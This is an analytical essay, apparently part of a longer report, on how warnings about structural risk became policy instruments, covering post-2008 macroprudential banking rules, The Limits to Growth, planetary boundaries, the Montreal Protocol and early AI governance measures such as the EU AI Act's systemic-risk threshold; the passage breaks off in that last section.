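Bank regulators had a good explanation of one structural risk for years before they did much about it. This was *systemic risk*, the risk that distress spreads and disables the whole financial system. Before 2008, most bank regulation was *microprudential*, meaning it aimed to keep each firm sound, rather than *macroprudential*, meaning it aimed to keep the whole system stable. The financial crisis then gave governments a reason to act on the explanation, and they created instruments that are still in use.

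### The diagnosis before the crisis

Andrew Crockett ran the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. In a speech to banking supervisors, *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability* (Crockett, 2000), he disputed the idea that a financial system is stable as long as every institution in it is sound. In a recession, a prudent bank lends less. If all banks do so, the economy shrinks further, more borrowers default, and the banks end up worse off.

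In a boom, rising property prices make loans look safe, so banks lend more, which pushes prices up again. Measures of risk tend to be lowest near the peak, when the danger is greatest. Crockett therefore wanted banks to build up their defences in good years, because nobody can predict when the bad ones will start.

One cautious banker can't do much about this. In *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, Borio (2003) asked whether a bank manager could reasonably be expected to accept a sure loss of market share in a boom for a distant hope of regaining it in a slump. He compared this choice to a prisoner's dilemma, which is also the structure of the game with two AI developers.

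Borio also thought the most damaging crises usually came from many banks being exposed to the same risk, such as a fall in property prices. He questioned the common view of a crisis as one bank failing and bringing down the others. Limiting what banks owe each other does little to reduce their exposure to a shared risk.

### Why the diagnosis had few instruments

Borio called one part of his paper "From diagnosis to remedies", but conceded there that it was "at best possible to sketch out broad directions for change". Crockett had listed some possible tools, including capital requirements, limits on mortgage size relative to property value, and rules on how much banks set aside for bad loans. Neither said how far to tighten these rules, or when.

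The data were part of the problem. The BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) described the available indicators as "micro data grossed up to macroprudential dimensions". Adding up figures from individual banks didn't show how their problems might interact.

Authority was also scattered across institutions. Many supervisors had a legal duty to protect depositors rather than the economy as a whole. If they wanted banks to set aside more money in good years, tax authorities and accountants might object. Central banks controlled interest rates, which strongly affect lending.

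There was also little political demand. According to *Building on the counter cyclical consensus*, a paper from the time of the crisis, support for rules that tighten in booms had previously come mainly from a few academics, the United Nations and the BIS. Spain was the exception. It made its banks set aside more in good years from 2000, so at least one such rule was feasible without a global crisis. Elsewhere progress was slow. In *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, Knight (2006) reviewed the six years since Crockett's speech and still found analytical, institutional and political obstacles.

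### A buffer that follows the credit cycle

The *countercyclical capital buffer* is the clearest example of the diagnosis being turned into an instrument. A bank's capital is, roughly, the funding from its owners, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Regulators use the buffer to make banks hold more capital when credit is growing too fast, and let them draw on it when trouble comes.

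The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how to choose the size. The committee, which sets international standards for banks, proposed a guide with three steps:

1. Divide total credit to households and non-financial companies by GDP.
2. Subtract the long-term trend of this ratio. The result is the *credit-to-GDP gap*, in percentage points.
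3. Convert the gap into a buffer, as a percentage of *risk-weighted assets*, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones.

The guide gives a buffer of zero if the gap is 2 points or less, and 2.5% if it is 10 points or more. In between, the buffer rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 points therefore gives 2.5% × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.25%. A bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra £1.25 billion of capital.

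The committee published the UK's gaps for the years before the crisis, so it's possible to calculate what the guide would have recommended.

| Quarter | UK gap (points) | Buffer from the guide |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q2 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005 Q4 | 4.9 | 0.91% |
| 2006 Q1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006 Q3 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 (crisis begins) | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

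The guide would have given a warning three years before the crisis, but banks get up to 12 months to comply with an increase, so the full buffer might have taken effect only as the crisis began. The last row shows a worse problem. By early 2009 GDP was falling while the stock of credit was still large, so the gap kept widening. Anyone who followed the formula mechanically would have kept the buffer at its maximum just when banks needed to use it.

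For this reason, the committee tells authorities to use their judgement and to release the buffer promptly under stress. ECB (2019) calls the combination of a formula and judgement "guided discretion". This combination makes the rule less rigid but gives officials more room not to act.

The committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by looking at 24 past banking crises, so their good record on those crises probably overstates how well they will predict new ones. The guide still missed some, including Germany's 2007 crisis, which the committee attributes to German banks' exposures abroad. Germany's gap averaged about −11 points in the year before that crisis. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts that many criticisms of the gap have merit but defends it as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises.

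The design also deals with competition between countries. If a country raises its buffer, other countries are expected to apply the same rate, up to 2.5%, to their own banks' loans there. A bank with 60% of its lending in a country with a 1.25% buffer and 40% in a country with none needs a buffer of 0.75%, wherever it has its headquarters. Foreign banks therefore can't easily undercut local ones. A state that regulates AI developers on its own faces the same problem of foreign competitors undercutting local firms.

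A bank that dips into its capital buffers can stay open, but it must keep more of its profits instead of paying them out. Under the rules published by the BIS, a bank whose core capital is just above the 4.5% minimum must retain all its earnings. A bank just under 7% must retain 40%, and one above 7% can pay out as much as it likes if no other buffer applies. Elinor Ostrom found graduated sanctions of this kind in well-run commons.

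Even with a crisis to motivate governments, the countercyclical capital buffer took more than eight years to go from guidance to full effect. According to the BIS's *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)*, the phase-in began in 2016 and ended in January 2019.

### Surcharges, stress tests and mortgage limits

Borio noted in 2003 that size was the one part of a bank's systemic importance that regulators could measure fairly easily, and that they could require larger banks to hold more capital. The Basel Committee later imposed such a requirement on the most systemically important global banks. It scores them on size, connections to other institutions, complexity, cross-border activity and how hard they would be to replace. Banks with higher scores face a higher capital surcharge, in practice between 1% and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. The committee also set a 3.5% tier, intended to be empty,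 to discourage the largest banks from growing further.

A surcharge makes a bank pay for some of the danger it creates for others. But banks can also respond by managing the score that determines the surcharge. Markus Behn and colleagues at the European Central Bank found that banks temporarily reduced some of the activities that count towards this score at the end of the year, when regulators measured them.

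*Stress tests* estimate whether banks would have enough capital left after a severe hypothetical recession. In 2009 the US Federal Reserve tested the 19 largest American bank holding companies and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. The Treasury was ready to provide capital if investors would not. Seven of 91 banks failed Europe's test the following year. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but a few months later the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. Stress tests are therefore useful only if the scenario is harsh enough and someone has the power to make banks fix the weaknesses identified.

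*Limits on mortgage lending* restrict how much people can borrow relative to their income or the value of the home. From 2014, for example, the UK told larger lenders to make no more than 15% of their new mortgages at 4.5 or more times the borrower's income. Such limits reduce risk directly, but they also prevent some people from buying a home.

Governments also created or strengthened bodies to watch the system as a whole. Their powers differ a lot.

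| Body | Created | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board (FSB), international | 2009 | Coordinates and recommends, with no legal power over countries |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), US | 2010 | Can place important non-bank firms under Federal Reserve supervision |
| European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), EU | 2010 | Issues warnings and recommendations, which the recipients must follow or explain why not |
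| Financial Policy Committee (FPC), UK | 2011, with legal powers from 2013 | Sets the countercyclical buffer and can give binding directions to regulators |

Of these, only the FPC can itself tighten a major instrument for a whole banking system. The ESRB can identify the same danger but has to persuade national authorities to act.

### Evidence on the effects

Eugenio Cerutti, Stijn Claessens and Luc Laeven (2017) used an IMF survey to record which macroprudential measures 119 countries had in place between 2000 and 2013, and compared the number of measures with the growth of credit and house prices. Countries that used more measures generally had slower credit growth, especially in lending to households. The association was weaker in countries with more developed and open financial systems, and the measures worked less well in busts. Countries that used them also had more cross-border borrowing,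 which suggests that some borrowers avoided the rules.

This kind of study can't fully separate the effect of a policy from the circumstances in which governments adopt it. If they tighten rules because credit is booming, the policy will look less effective than it is. In a later IMF meta-analysis, Juliana Araujo and colleagues (2020) combined more than 6,000 estimates from 58 studies. They found statistically significant effects on credit, which varied considerably between instruments, and weaker, less precisely estimated effects on house prices. Tightening had more effect than loosening. They also found significant evidence that activity moved to places the rules didn't cover.

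Slower credit growth is only an intermediate goal. Crises are rare, so it is much harder to show that these measures prevent them. The Spanish rule provides some evidence that buffers reduce the damage once a crisis has begun. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues (2017) compared lending to the same firms by different banks, and found that each extra percentage point of buffer raised credit to firms by about 9 percentage points in bad times. Employment at those firms also held up better. But the buffers were far too small for Spain's property crash, and in 2012 the government borrowed about €41 billion from the euro area's rescue fund to support its banks.

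The countercyclical buffer had its first large test in March 2020, when the pandemic hit. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee cut the UK's rate from 1% to zero and cancelled a planned increase to 2%. The Bank estimated that this could support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. It's hard to say how much the cut achieved, because the estimate was of banks' capacity to lend rather than a measured effect, and governments were guaranteeing many loans at the same time.

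National authorities in the euro area freed only about €20 billion of capital by releasing this and similar buffers, because most of them had built up very little. Cyril Couaillier and colleagues found that during the pandemic, euro-area banks close to the capital level at which payout restrictions begin lent less than banks with more capital above it. That supports the idea of a buffer that authorities can explicitly release, since banks seem reluctant to use the others.

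Regulators have changed the buffer in response. The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) says that authorities may keep it above zero in normal times, so that they can release it after a shock unrelated to credit, such as a pandemic. This reduces the need to spot a boom in time. The UK adopted a normal rate of about 1% in 2016.

### Where the regulation leaked or weakened

Rules for banks encourage lending to move elsewhere. Between 1998 and 2007, UK regulators set different capital requirements for different banks, which let Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek (2014) study the effects. When a bank's requirement rose, it lent less, but branches of foreign banks, which the UK's capital rules did not cover, lent more, offsetting about a third of the reduction.

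A similar shift happened in American mortgages after 2008. Greg Buchak and colleagues (2018) found that non-bank lenders' share of new mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, and used a model to estimate that tighter bank regulation accounted for roughly 60% of the growth. By the FSB's count, financial firms other than banks held about half of the world's financial assets in 2023, although that figure includes pension funds and insurers, which are often heavily regulated in other ways.

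FSOC was supposed to deal with firms outside banking that could endanger the financial system. In December 2014 it designated the insurer MetLife as systemically important, which would have brought the company under Federal Reserve supervision. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation because FSOC had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial trouble, and had not considered the costs to the company. The government later dropped its appeal. FSOC had designated four nonbank firms, and by October 2018 none was still designated.

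The ruling shows how hard it can be to defend a structural diagnosis in court. FSOC was mainly concerned with how MetLife's failure would affect others, but the judge also wanted an assessment of how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress. A regulator that wants to impose duties on an AI company because society depends on it could face the same demand.

Authorities have also been slow to tighten in good times. Before the pandemic, most euro-area countries had a countercyclical buffer of zero, and the Federal Reserve had never raised the US one. This was partly because credit gaps were often negative after the crisis, and the guide then recommended a buffer of zero. But officials also have reason to hesitate before restricting lending in a boom, because the costs are visible, the crisis may never come, and they get little recognition if it doesn't. The Basel Committee's 2026 guidelines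 mention "potential inaction bias" and suggest that buffers for particular sectors might be easier to use.

Rules can also be loosened as memories of a crisis fade. In 2018, Congress raised the asset threshold at which the strictest US bank rules automatically applied from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The government treated its failure as a systemic risk and protected all its depositors. In its own review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed the looser rules and less assertive supervision.

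### What made the conversion possible

The crisis gave governments a strong reason to act, because they had rescued banks with public money and their tax revenues had fallen. But it doesn't by itself explain which reforms they chose. Crockett and Borio had spent years explaining why sound banks could endanger each other, so an alternative was available when confidence in the old approach collapsed. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows.

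Regulators already licensed and inspected banks and could restrict their profits, so governments could use these powers for a new purpose. Banks already reported their balance sheets, and many countries had long records of credit and GDP. Capital requirements were also easy to adjust. A regulator that already requires 7% can require 8% without creating a new kind of duty.

One case can't prove that all four conditions are necessary. Spain acted without a global crisis, and some Asian authorities limited mortgage lending long before 2008. The conditions are better seen as having made conversion easier. A proposal that lacks all of them needs another explanation of how it would succeed.

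### Which of these conditions AI has

The most direct attempt to carry the concept over to AI is by Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. They suggest four criteria for calling a risk systemic: the scale of the damage, harm to society beyond the sum of individual harms, possible irreversibility, and complex connections that let failures spread. They then distinguish four levels at which such risks can arise:

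- **A single model.** Hundreds of applications rely on the same model, so its errors appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
- **Several models.** Firms use models trained on similar data, which fail together or make traders follow the same strategy.
- **A model within a platform.** A social network's algorithms spread harmful AI output to millions of people.
- **A model within an institution.** Police use a system that reproduces past bias when it decides where to send officers.

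This addresses their main criticism of the EU's AI Act, that it treats only the most powerful models as sources of systemic risk. Borio's point about common exposures suggests that an old, less capable model that every employer uses to screen applicants could do more systemic damage than a highly capable one that few people use.

They propose broadening the legal definition, making companies assess collective harms, and assessing AI and platforms together when a company combines them. These are real changes to legal instruments, and EU legislators, regulators and the companies are clearly the ones who would act. But the framework has no equivalent of the credit-to-GDP gap. It sets no threshold for how many employers would have to share a model before a regulator should act, and it doesn't specify what the regulator should then require.

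Hacker and colleagues slightly overstate the contrast between the AI Act and financial regulation, which they say uses precise technical definitions. The EU's legal definition of systemic risk in finance, which they quote, begins with "a risk of disruption in the financial system" and is also very broad. Regulators added the precision later, through indicators and thresholds. AI governance may therefore need better measurements more than a better definition.

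AI used within finance meets most of the conditions, because financial regulators and their instruments already exist. SUERF's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* identifies five features of AI that could amplify financial risk: concentration among suppliers, similar models, difficulty of monitoring, excessive trust, and speed. It recommends competition and consumer protection policies, along with adjustments to existing financial regulation. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a list of triggers is not an analysis of systemic risk, and recommends focusing on the few basic vulnerabilities behind them. For example, if AI makes investors sell the same assets at the same time, regulators can treat this as a new cause of a familiar problem.

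The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) expects private firms to pull further ahead of the authorities in using AI, which could make supervision ineffective. Supervisors are paying attention, though. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, told G20 finance ministers in August that frontier AI was among the most pressing emerging risks.

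Outside finance, the conditions become harder to meet.

| Condition | AI within finance | Competition between AI developers | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis that motivates governments | 2008 still does, to some extent | Serious warnings, but no loss on the scale of 2008 | None, and the process may never produce one |
| A regulator with authority | Yes | Partly, through state and EU laws | None for the economy as a whole |
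| Regular data | Good on firms' finances, weaker on their use of AI | Some, from disclosures and future audits | Mostly proposals, such as RAND's measures of who can decide |
| An adjustable instrument | Capital requirements and stress tests | Few: thresholds determine who is covered more than how much they must do | None in use |

Governments could use an adjustable requirement to address one part of gradual disempowerment. For example, they could require a benefits agency to keep enough trained staff to handle a share of its cases without AI. The required share could be zero while AI decides less than 20% of cases, then rise linearly to 10% when AI decides 60%. At 40%, the agency would need staff for 5% of its cases. Like bank capital, these staff would be an expense in normal times but provide a reserve if the system failed.

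The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody could currently choose much better ones. The Basel Committee had data on 24 banking crises when it chose its thresholds, and there is no comparable record of societies becoming too dependent on AI. Starting one doesn't require a crisis or an agreed threshold. The UK figures in the committee's guide use a series that begins in 1963, long before anyone planned to set a capital buffer with it.

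## Systems-science warnings that rarely became policy instruments

The economists who warned about systemic risk before 2008 were writing for officials who already supervised banks. Warnings about civilisation as a whole reach far more readers, but few of those readers have comparable powers. The best-known example is *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972), which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote for the Club of Rome, an informal group of about seventy scientists, industrialists and civil servants. The researchers concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if it continued unchanged, and that population and industry would then most probably decline suddenly.

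Dartmouth Library puts the report's sales at more than 10 million copies, while a 2008 press release from the Australian research agency CSIRO, *Reducing consumption key to a sustainable future*, puts them at more than 30 million.

### How World3 works

The book's computer model, World3, tracks *stocks*, which are quantities that build up or run down over time, such as population, industrial capital, pollution and non-renewable resources. Births add to the population and deaths reduce it, while investment adds factories and depreciation removes them.

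Two feedback loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, some of which goes into building further factories. Other loops hold growth back, for example by raising the death rate when food runs short.

These restraining loops act after delays, so the model tends to overshoot. If every couple began having only two children, population would still grow for decades, because so many future parents are already alive. Pollution also builds up before it severely harms health and harvests.

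In the "standard run", people go on behaving much as they did between 1900 and 1970. As they use up the best ores, mining needs more capital, which leaves less for investment. Eventually investment can't replace the machinery that wears out. Industry shrinks, and farms and hospitals lose the supplies they depend on. Population rises for a while longer, then falls as more people die.

The standard run assumes enough resources in 1970 for 250 years at that year's rate of use. If use grew by 4% a year, the supply would last only about 61 years, and twice the supply would last about 78, just 17 years longer. When Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources in the model, industry grew larger and pollution caused the collapse instead.

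They also tried holding population constant, but industrial growth then exhausted the resources. Holding capital constant as well prevented the sudden collapse, though output still declined slowly. The model became stable only when they combined these limits with much cleaner and more efficient production. In that run, average income was about half the US level of the time and three times the world average. When they delayed a similar set of policies from 1975 to 2000, the model no longer stabilized.

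### A goal without a plan

The stable run required births to equal deaths from 1975 and investment to equal depreciation from 1990. Resource use and pollution per unit of output had to fall to a quarter of their 1970 levels. These are clear targets, but Meadows and colleagues described the rule on births as an experimental device, not necessarily a political recommendation. They admitted they could say "very little at this point" about the practical steps towards a stable world.

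The book does mention two ideas that could have become policy instruments, but it gives them one sentence. Governments could make prices include the full cost of pollution and resource depletion, or require anyone who uses river water to draw it from downstream of their own waste pipe.

In a commentary printed with the report, the Club of Rome's executive committee was more specific about who should act. It wanted rich countries to slow the growth of their own material output first, while helping poorer countries grow faster. It also planned a forum where politicians and scientists could discuss the problem. The committee didn't explain why a government that depended on voters' incomes rising would agree to slow that rise.

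### Nordhaus's objections

The economist William Nordhaus first attacked this kind of modelling in 1973, in a paper about the prototype that Jay Forrester had built at MIT. *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018), by Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends the book, quotes Nordhaus's complaint that no relationship in the prototype came from actual data. Nordhaus compared Forrester's assumption about income and birth rates with figures from real countries, and the two seemed to conflict.

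In *The debate on World dynamics* (1974), which Bardi also quotes, Forrester, Low and Mass replied that Nordhaus had taken one equation and held everything else constant, whereas food, crowding and pollution had all varied in the real countries. That is a fair answer about the birth rates, but it doesn't show that the other equations were right. In World3, for instance, Meadows and colleagues called the effect of pollution on life expectancy a "best guess", although they reported that changing it made little difference to the overall pattern.

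Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, responded to a sequel that used nearly the same model. His main objection was that World3 left out continuing technological progress and allowed little substitution of plentiful inputs for scarce ones. He built a simple growth model to show how much this mattered. Land and natural resources together account for 0.2 of output in it, and resources alone for 0.1. If population grows by 1% a year and resource use falls by 0.5% a year, the progress needed to keep income per person from falling is:

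0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

In his model, living standards decline forever if progress is slightly below 0.25% and rise forever if it is slightly above. Rich countries had historically managed 1% to 2%.

Nordhaus thought only evidence about substitution, technology and population could settle the dispute, and he did not claim that this proved the pessimists wrong. He accepted that prices can signal an absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it. He also argued that if a pollutant accumulates towards a catastrophic threshold and emissions stay in fixed proportion to output, general progress doesn't help, and growth can continue only if technology reduces emissions per unit of output. His example was carbon dioxide, though he added that nobody had shown the assumptions to be realistic.

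Nordhaus could more easily check one of the sequel's few precise proposals, that the world aim for industrial output of $350 per person, which it compared to South Korea's level. He put South Korea's output per person at $7,190. Dennis Meadows told him that the $350 referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but Nordhaus calculated that it was still too low by a factor of 11.

Other readers also doubted that the models were ready for use in policy. *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975), a critique published by RAND, concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case for their models. Nordhaus did give the MIT team some credit, saying in an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento* that its real contribution was to try to make explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only impressionistically.

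### What fifty years of data can show

Several later studies compared the scenarios with what happened, starting with *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008). *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (Turner, 2014) found that the standard run still fitted well after about forty years. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) found the closest fit with two other scenarios. Growth stops within about a decade in both, but only the one in which pollution causes the decline ends in collapse. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted a later version of World3 to match recent data and again got overshoot and collapse, with most peaks higher and a few years later.

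These results show that the model described growth reasonably well. They are much weaker evidence that it describes collapse, because the scenarios resemble each other until growth stops. Herrington found that the differences in fit between scenarios were rarely large. Recalibrating the model doesn't solve this problem, since a model built with strong limits and long delays will tend to overshoot whatever its starting values.

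The 1992 sequel's baseline run has already failed a clearer test. In Nordhaus's summary, the run showed food production per person peaking in 1994 and falling by 40% over the next three decades, but it actually rose. The modellers had always said their dates were not exact predictions, but a policymaker who planned for falling food supplies in the 1990s would have been badly wrong.

### What governments did after 1972

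The book deserves little credit for the United Nations' first major environmental conference, held in Stockholm three months after its publication, or for the UN environment programme that followed. The General Assembly had called the conference in 1968. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 also predated the book.

Sicco Mansholt came closest to turning the report into policy instruments. As a member of the European Commission, he read a draft of the report and wrote to the Commission's president in February 1972. He proposed certificates for clean, recyclable products, with tax advantages for certified goods and protection against uncertified imports. He also wanted Europeans to consume fewer material goods. A few weeks later he became president. Raymond Barre, the commissioner for economic affairs, opposed his ideas, and the Commission did not adopt the programme before Mansholt left office in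 January 1973.

President Carter commissioned a study of trends in population, resources and the environment through 2000. Officials published it in 1980 and followed it with dozens of recommendations in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan took office. Reagan's administration had little interest in them, and he later said publicly that there were no limits to growth.

These warnings may have had their most consequential influence in China. In 1978, the missile scientist Song Jian met European researchers who applied control theory to population. In *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that he brought back their methods and the Club of Rome's sense of crisis, and that his projections helped persuade leaders to adopt the one-child policy. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Yong Cai (2015) dispute his importance, because senior politicians already favoured strict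 limits and birth rates had fallen steeply during the 1970s. If Greenhalgh is right, a global model helped produce a powerful policy instrument, which was enforced partly through compulsory abortions and sterilisations.

### Planetary boundaries

In *A Safe Operating Space for Humanity* (2009), Johan Rockström and 28 colleagues identified nine environmental processes, including climate change, loss of biodiversity and ozone depletion, and proposed limits for seven of them. The limit for carbon dioxide was 350 parts per million, and the air already contained 387. They judged that people had crossed three of the limits. In September 2025, the *Planetary Health Check* from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research added ocean acidification to the crossed limits, bringing the total to seven of nine. Only ozone depletion and aerosols (fine particles in the air) were still within their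 limits.

A numerical limit is easier to use than a general warning, but a global limit doesn't determine what any one country must do. Katherine Richardson and colleagues (2023) put the planetary boundary for newly fixed nitrogen, mostly from fertiliser, at 62 million tonnes a year, against current use of 190 million. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that would be 7.75 kg each, and a country that uses 10 kg per person would have to cut its use by about 23%. If every country instead cut by the same percentage, the same country would have to cut by 67%. A country that uses 50 kg per person would prefer the second rule because its own cut would be smaller. The 2009 paper on planetary boundaries named no one to choose between such rules.

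Disagreement soon arose over who would bear the burden. An early draft for the UN's 2012 Rio+20 conference included planetary boundaries, but negotiators removed them, partly because some poorer countries feared that the idea would push poverty reduction aside. The European Union was more receptive. Its environment programme to 2030 aims for people to live well, and within planetary boundaries, by 2050 at the latest. The Science Based Targets Network turned related research into voluntary corporate targets for land and fresh water. GSK, Holcim and Kering were the first companies to adopt them, in 2024.

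The clearest test of whether such warnings could become policy took place in Switzerland. Campaigners proposed a constitutional amendment that would have given the country ten years to bring the environmental damage from its economy within its share of the planetary boundaries. The amendment specified who had to act, what they had to do and by when, but about 70% of voters rejected it in February 2025.

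### Polycrisis

*Global polycrisis*, by Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), defines a global polycrisis as a causal entanglement of crises in several global systems that significantly harms humanity's prospects. In this framework, a crisis begins when a fast trigger, such as a war, hits a system already under slow-moving stress. Crises can become linked because they share a stress, because one sets off another, or because they feed back on each other.

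These distinctions could help someone choose a remedy. If high energy prices cause a food crisis by making fertiliser expensive, a government could hold reserves of fertiliser or grain. If drought is damaging both hydropower and harvests, reserves would help for a season, but the government would also need to make both less dependent on the same rivers.

So far, though, the main actors named in this work are researchers and their funders. In 2022, Homer-Dixon and others called for an international research programme on the subject. The Cascade Institute in Canada, which he directs, looks for small interventions with large effects, and one of its projects promotes research into deep geothermal energy. That gives Canadian governments something specific to act on, but one could make much the same case for it without the concept of polycrisis. Polycrisis research has existed in its present form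 for only a few years, so it is too early to say that it has failed to produce policy instruments.

### The treaty that worked

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later.

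The protocol told governments what to do. Rich countries had to halve their consumption of five CFCs by 1998, and later amendments required complete phase-outs and covered many more chemicals. Several features made this easier than limiting economic growth:

- **Few producers.** A small number of chemical companies made most CFCs. DuPont alone made about a quarter.
- **Substitutes.** Companies could develop replacements and sell them, and DuPont, after years of opposing regulation, supported international limits from 1986.
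- **Measurement.** Governments could count production and trade, and scientists could detect CFCs in the air.
- **Trade restrictions.** Members stopped trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty.
- **Money.** From 1991, a fund paid poorer countries' extra costs of switching. It had received more than $4 billion by the early 2020s.

The trade restrictions also made staying out less attractive with each country that joined. Suppose a country saves 10 by continuing to use CFCs but loses 1 in trade for every other country that joins. It gains by staying out while fewer than ten others are members, and loses once there are more than ten. Money also mattered, because China and India joined only after governments agreed in 1990 to create the fund.

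Every UN member state has ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls. According to the 2022 scientific assessment by the World Meteorological Organization and UN agencies, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Guus Velders and colleagues (2007) estimated that the treaty would cut greenhouse gas emissions in 2010 by about five times the Kyoto Protocol's initial target, because CFCs also warm the climate.

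Measurement later proved useful. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. Other researchers traced at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted against illegal producers.

### Why so few warnings became instruments

| Case | Actor named | Action named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth* | The world's people, with rich countries first | Stop the growth of population and industrial capital | No government adopted the overall goal |
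| Planetary boundaries | None in the 2009 paper | Stay within global limits | An EU aim and voluntary company targets |
| Polycrisis research | Mainly researchers and their funders | Study how crises interact | A research field, still young |
| Montreal Protocol | Governments, which control producers and importers | Phase out listed chemicals by set dates | About 99% phased out |

A warning probably has to name an actor and an action to become a policy instrument, since somebody eventually has to draft the instrument, but naming them isn't enough. The table fits the explanation that warnings fail because they propose no specific measures, but Mansholt had proposed some by 1972, Carter's officials had a long list by 1981, and the Swiss proposal was ready to become law, and all of them failed.

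Cost explains those failures better. Limits on growth or total consumption would have affected almost every industry and household, whereas ending CFCs mainly affected a few companies that could sell substitutes. Powerful interests are only part of this explanation, because ordinary voters rejected the Swiss proposal, although business groups had campaigned against it.

Distrust of the model clearly damaged *The Limits to Growth*, and some of it was deserved, but distrust is a less convincing explanation for why such warnings in general rarely became policy. The science of ozone was also uncertain in 1987, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before researchers had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole. Planetary boundaries rest on much more measurement than World3 did, yet still have few binding instruments. The ozone scientists did have the advantage that a few years of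 observation could confirm their main claim, whereas nobody can confirm a forecast of global collapse before the collapse happens.

Another possibility is that the warnings worked slowly, by changing what officials take for granted. The EU's aim for 2050 is some evidence of this, and China's population policy may be stronger evidence. But slow influence is hard to disprove, because almost any environmental law since 1972 could be counted as a late success of *The Limits to Growth*, even if it would have passed without the book.

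The record therefore best supports a combination of missing levers and high costs, but four cases can't show how much each contributed. Montreal had few producers, good substitutes, measurable emissions, trade restrictions and a fund, so comparing it with the others can't show which of these it needed. These cases are also famous, and people may have forgotten warnings that officials acted on quickly and quietly, so warnings may lead to policy more often than these cases suggest.

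A comparison within the ozone treaty avoids some of these problems. The treaty also covered methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers used to clean soil, with the same fund and similar trade rules. But methyl bromide had many users, and some, such as Californian strawberry growers, had no equally good substitute. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, apart from exempted uses. That year, the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of its 1991 consumption, and strawberry growers kept theirs until 2016. The phase-out eventually succeeded, which suggests that the lack of an equally good substitute can delay a well-designed instrument for a decade without making it fail.

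## Structural AI risk proposals that became measures and those that stalled

AI policy is young, but some proposals about structural AI risk have already become official measures. The EU regulates the most capable general-purpose models because of the systemic risks they may create. The United States and China have both affirmed that people must control the use of nuclear weapons. New York State asks employers whether automation caused their layoffs.

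Other proposals have stalled, including a promise by AI companies to share extreme profits, taxes on robots or AI use, and an EU directive on liability. Proposals to slow the race between developers were still under discussion in December 2026.

These are well-known cases rather than a random sample, so they can't show how often proposals succeed. They are more useful for checking whether an adopted measure still reflected the structural part of the diagnosis and whether it changed anybody's behaviour.

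### Systemic risk in the EU AI Act

Companies build thousands of products on a small number of general-purpose models, so a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. The AI Act addresses part of this concern. It defines a systemic risk as one that has a significant effect on the EU market, either through a model's wide reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. But the definition covers only risks specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

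The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations, to train it. A common rule of thumb for this total is 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. By this estimate, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, while training one with 70 billion parameters on the same text takes only about 6.3 × 10²⁴.

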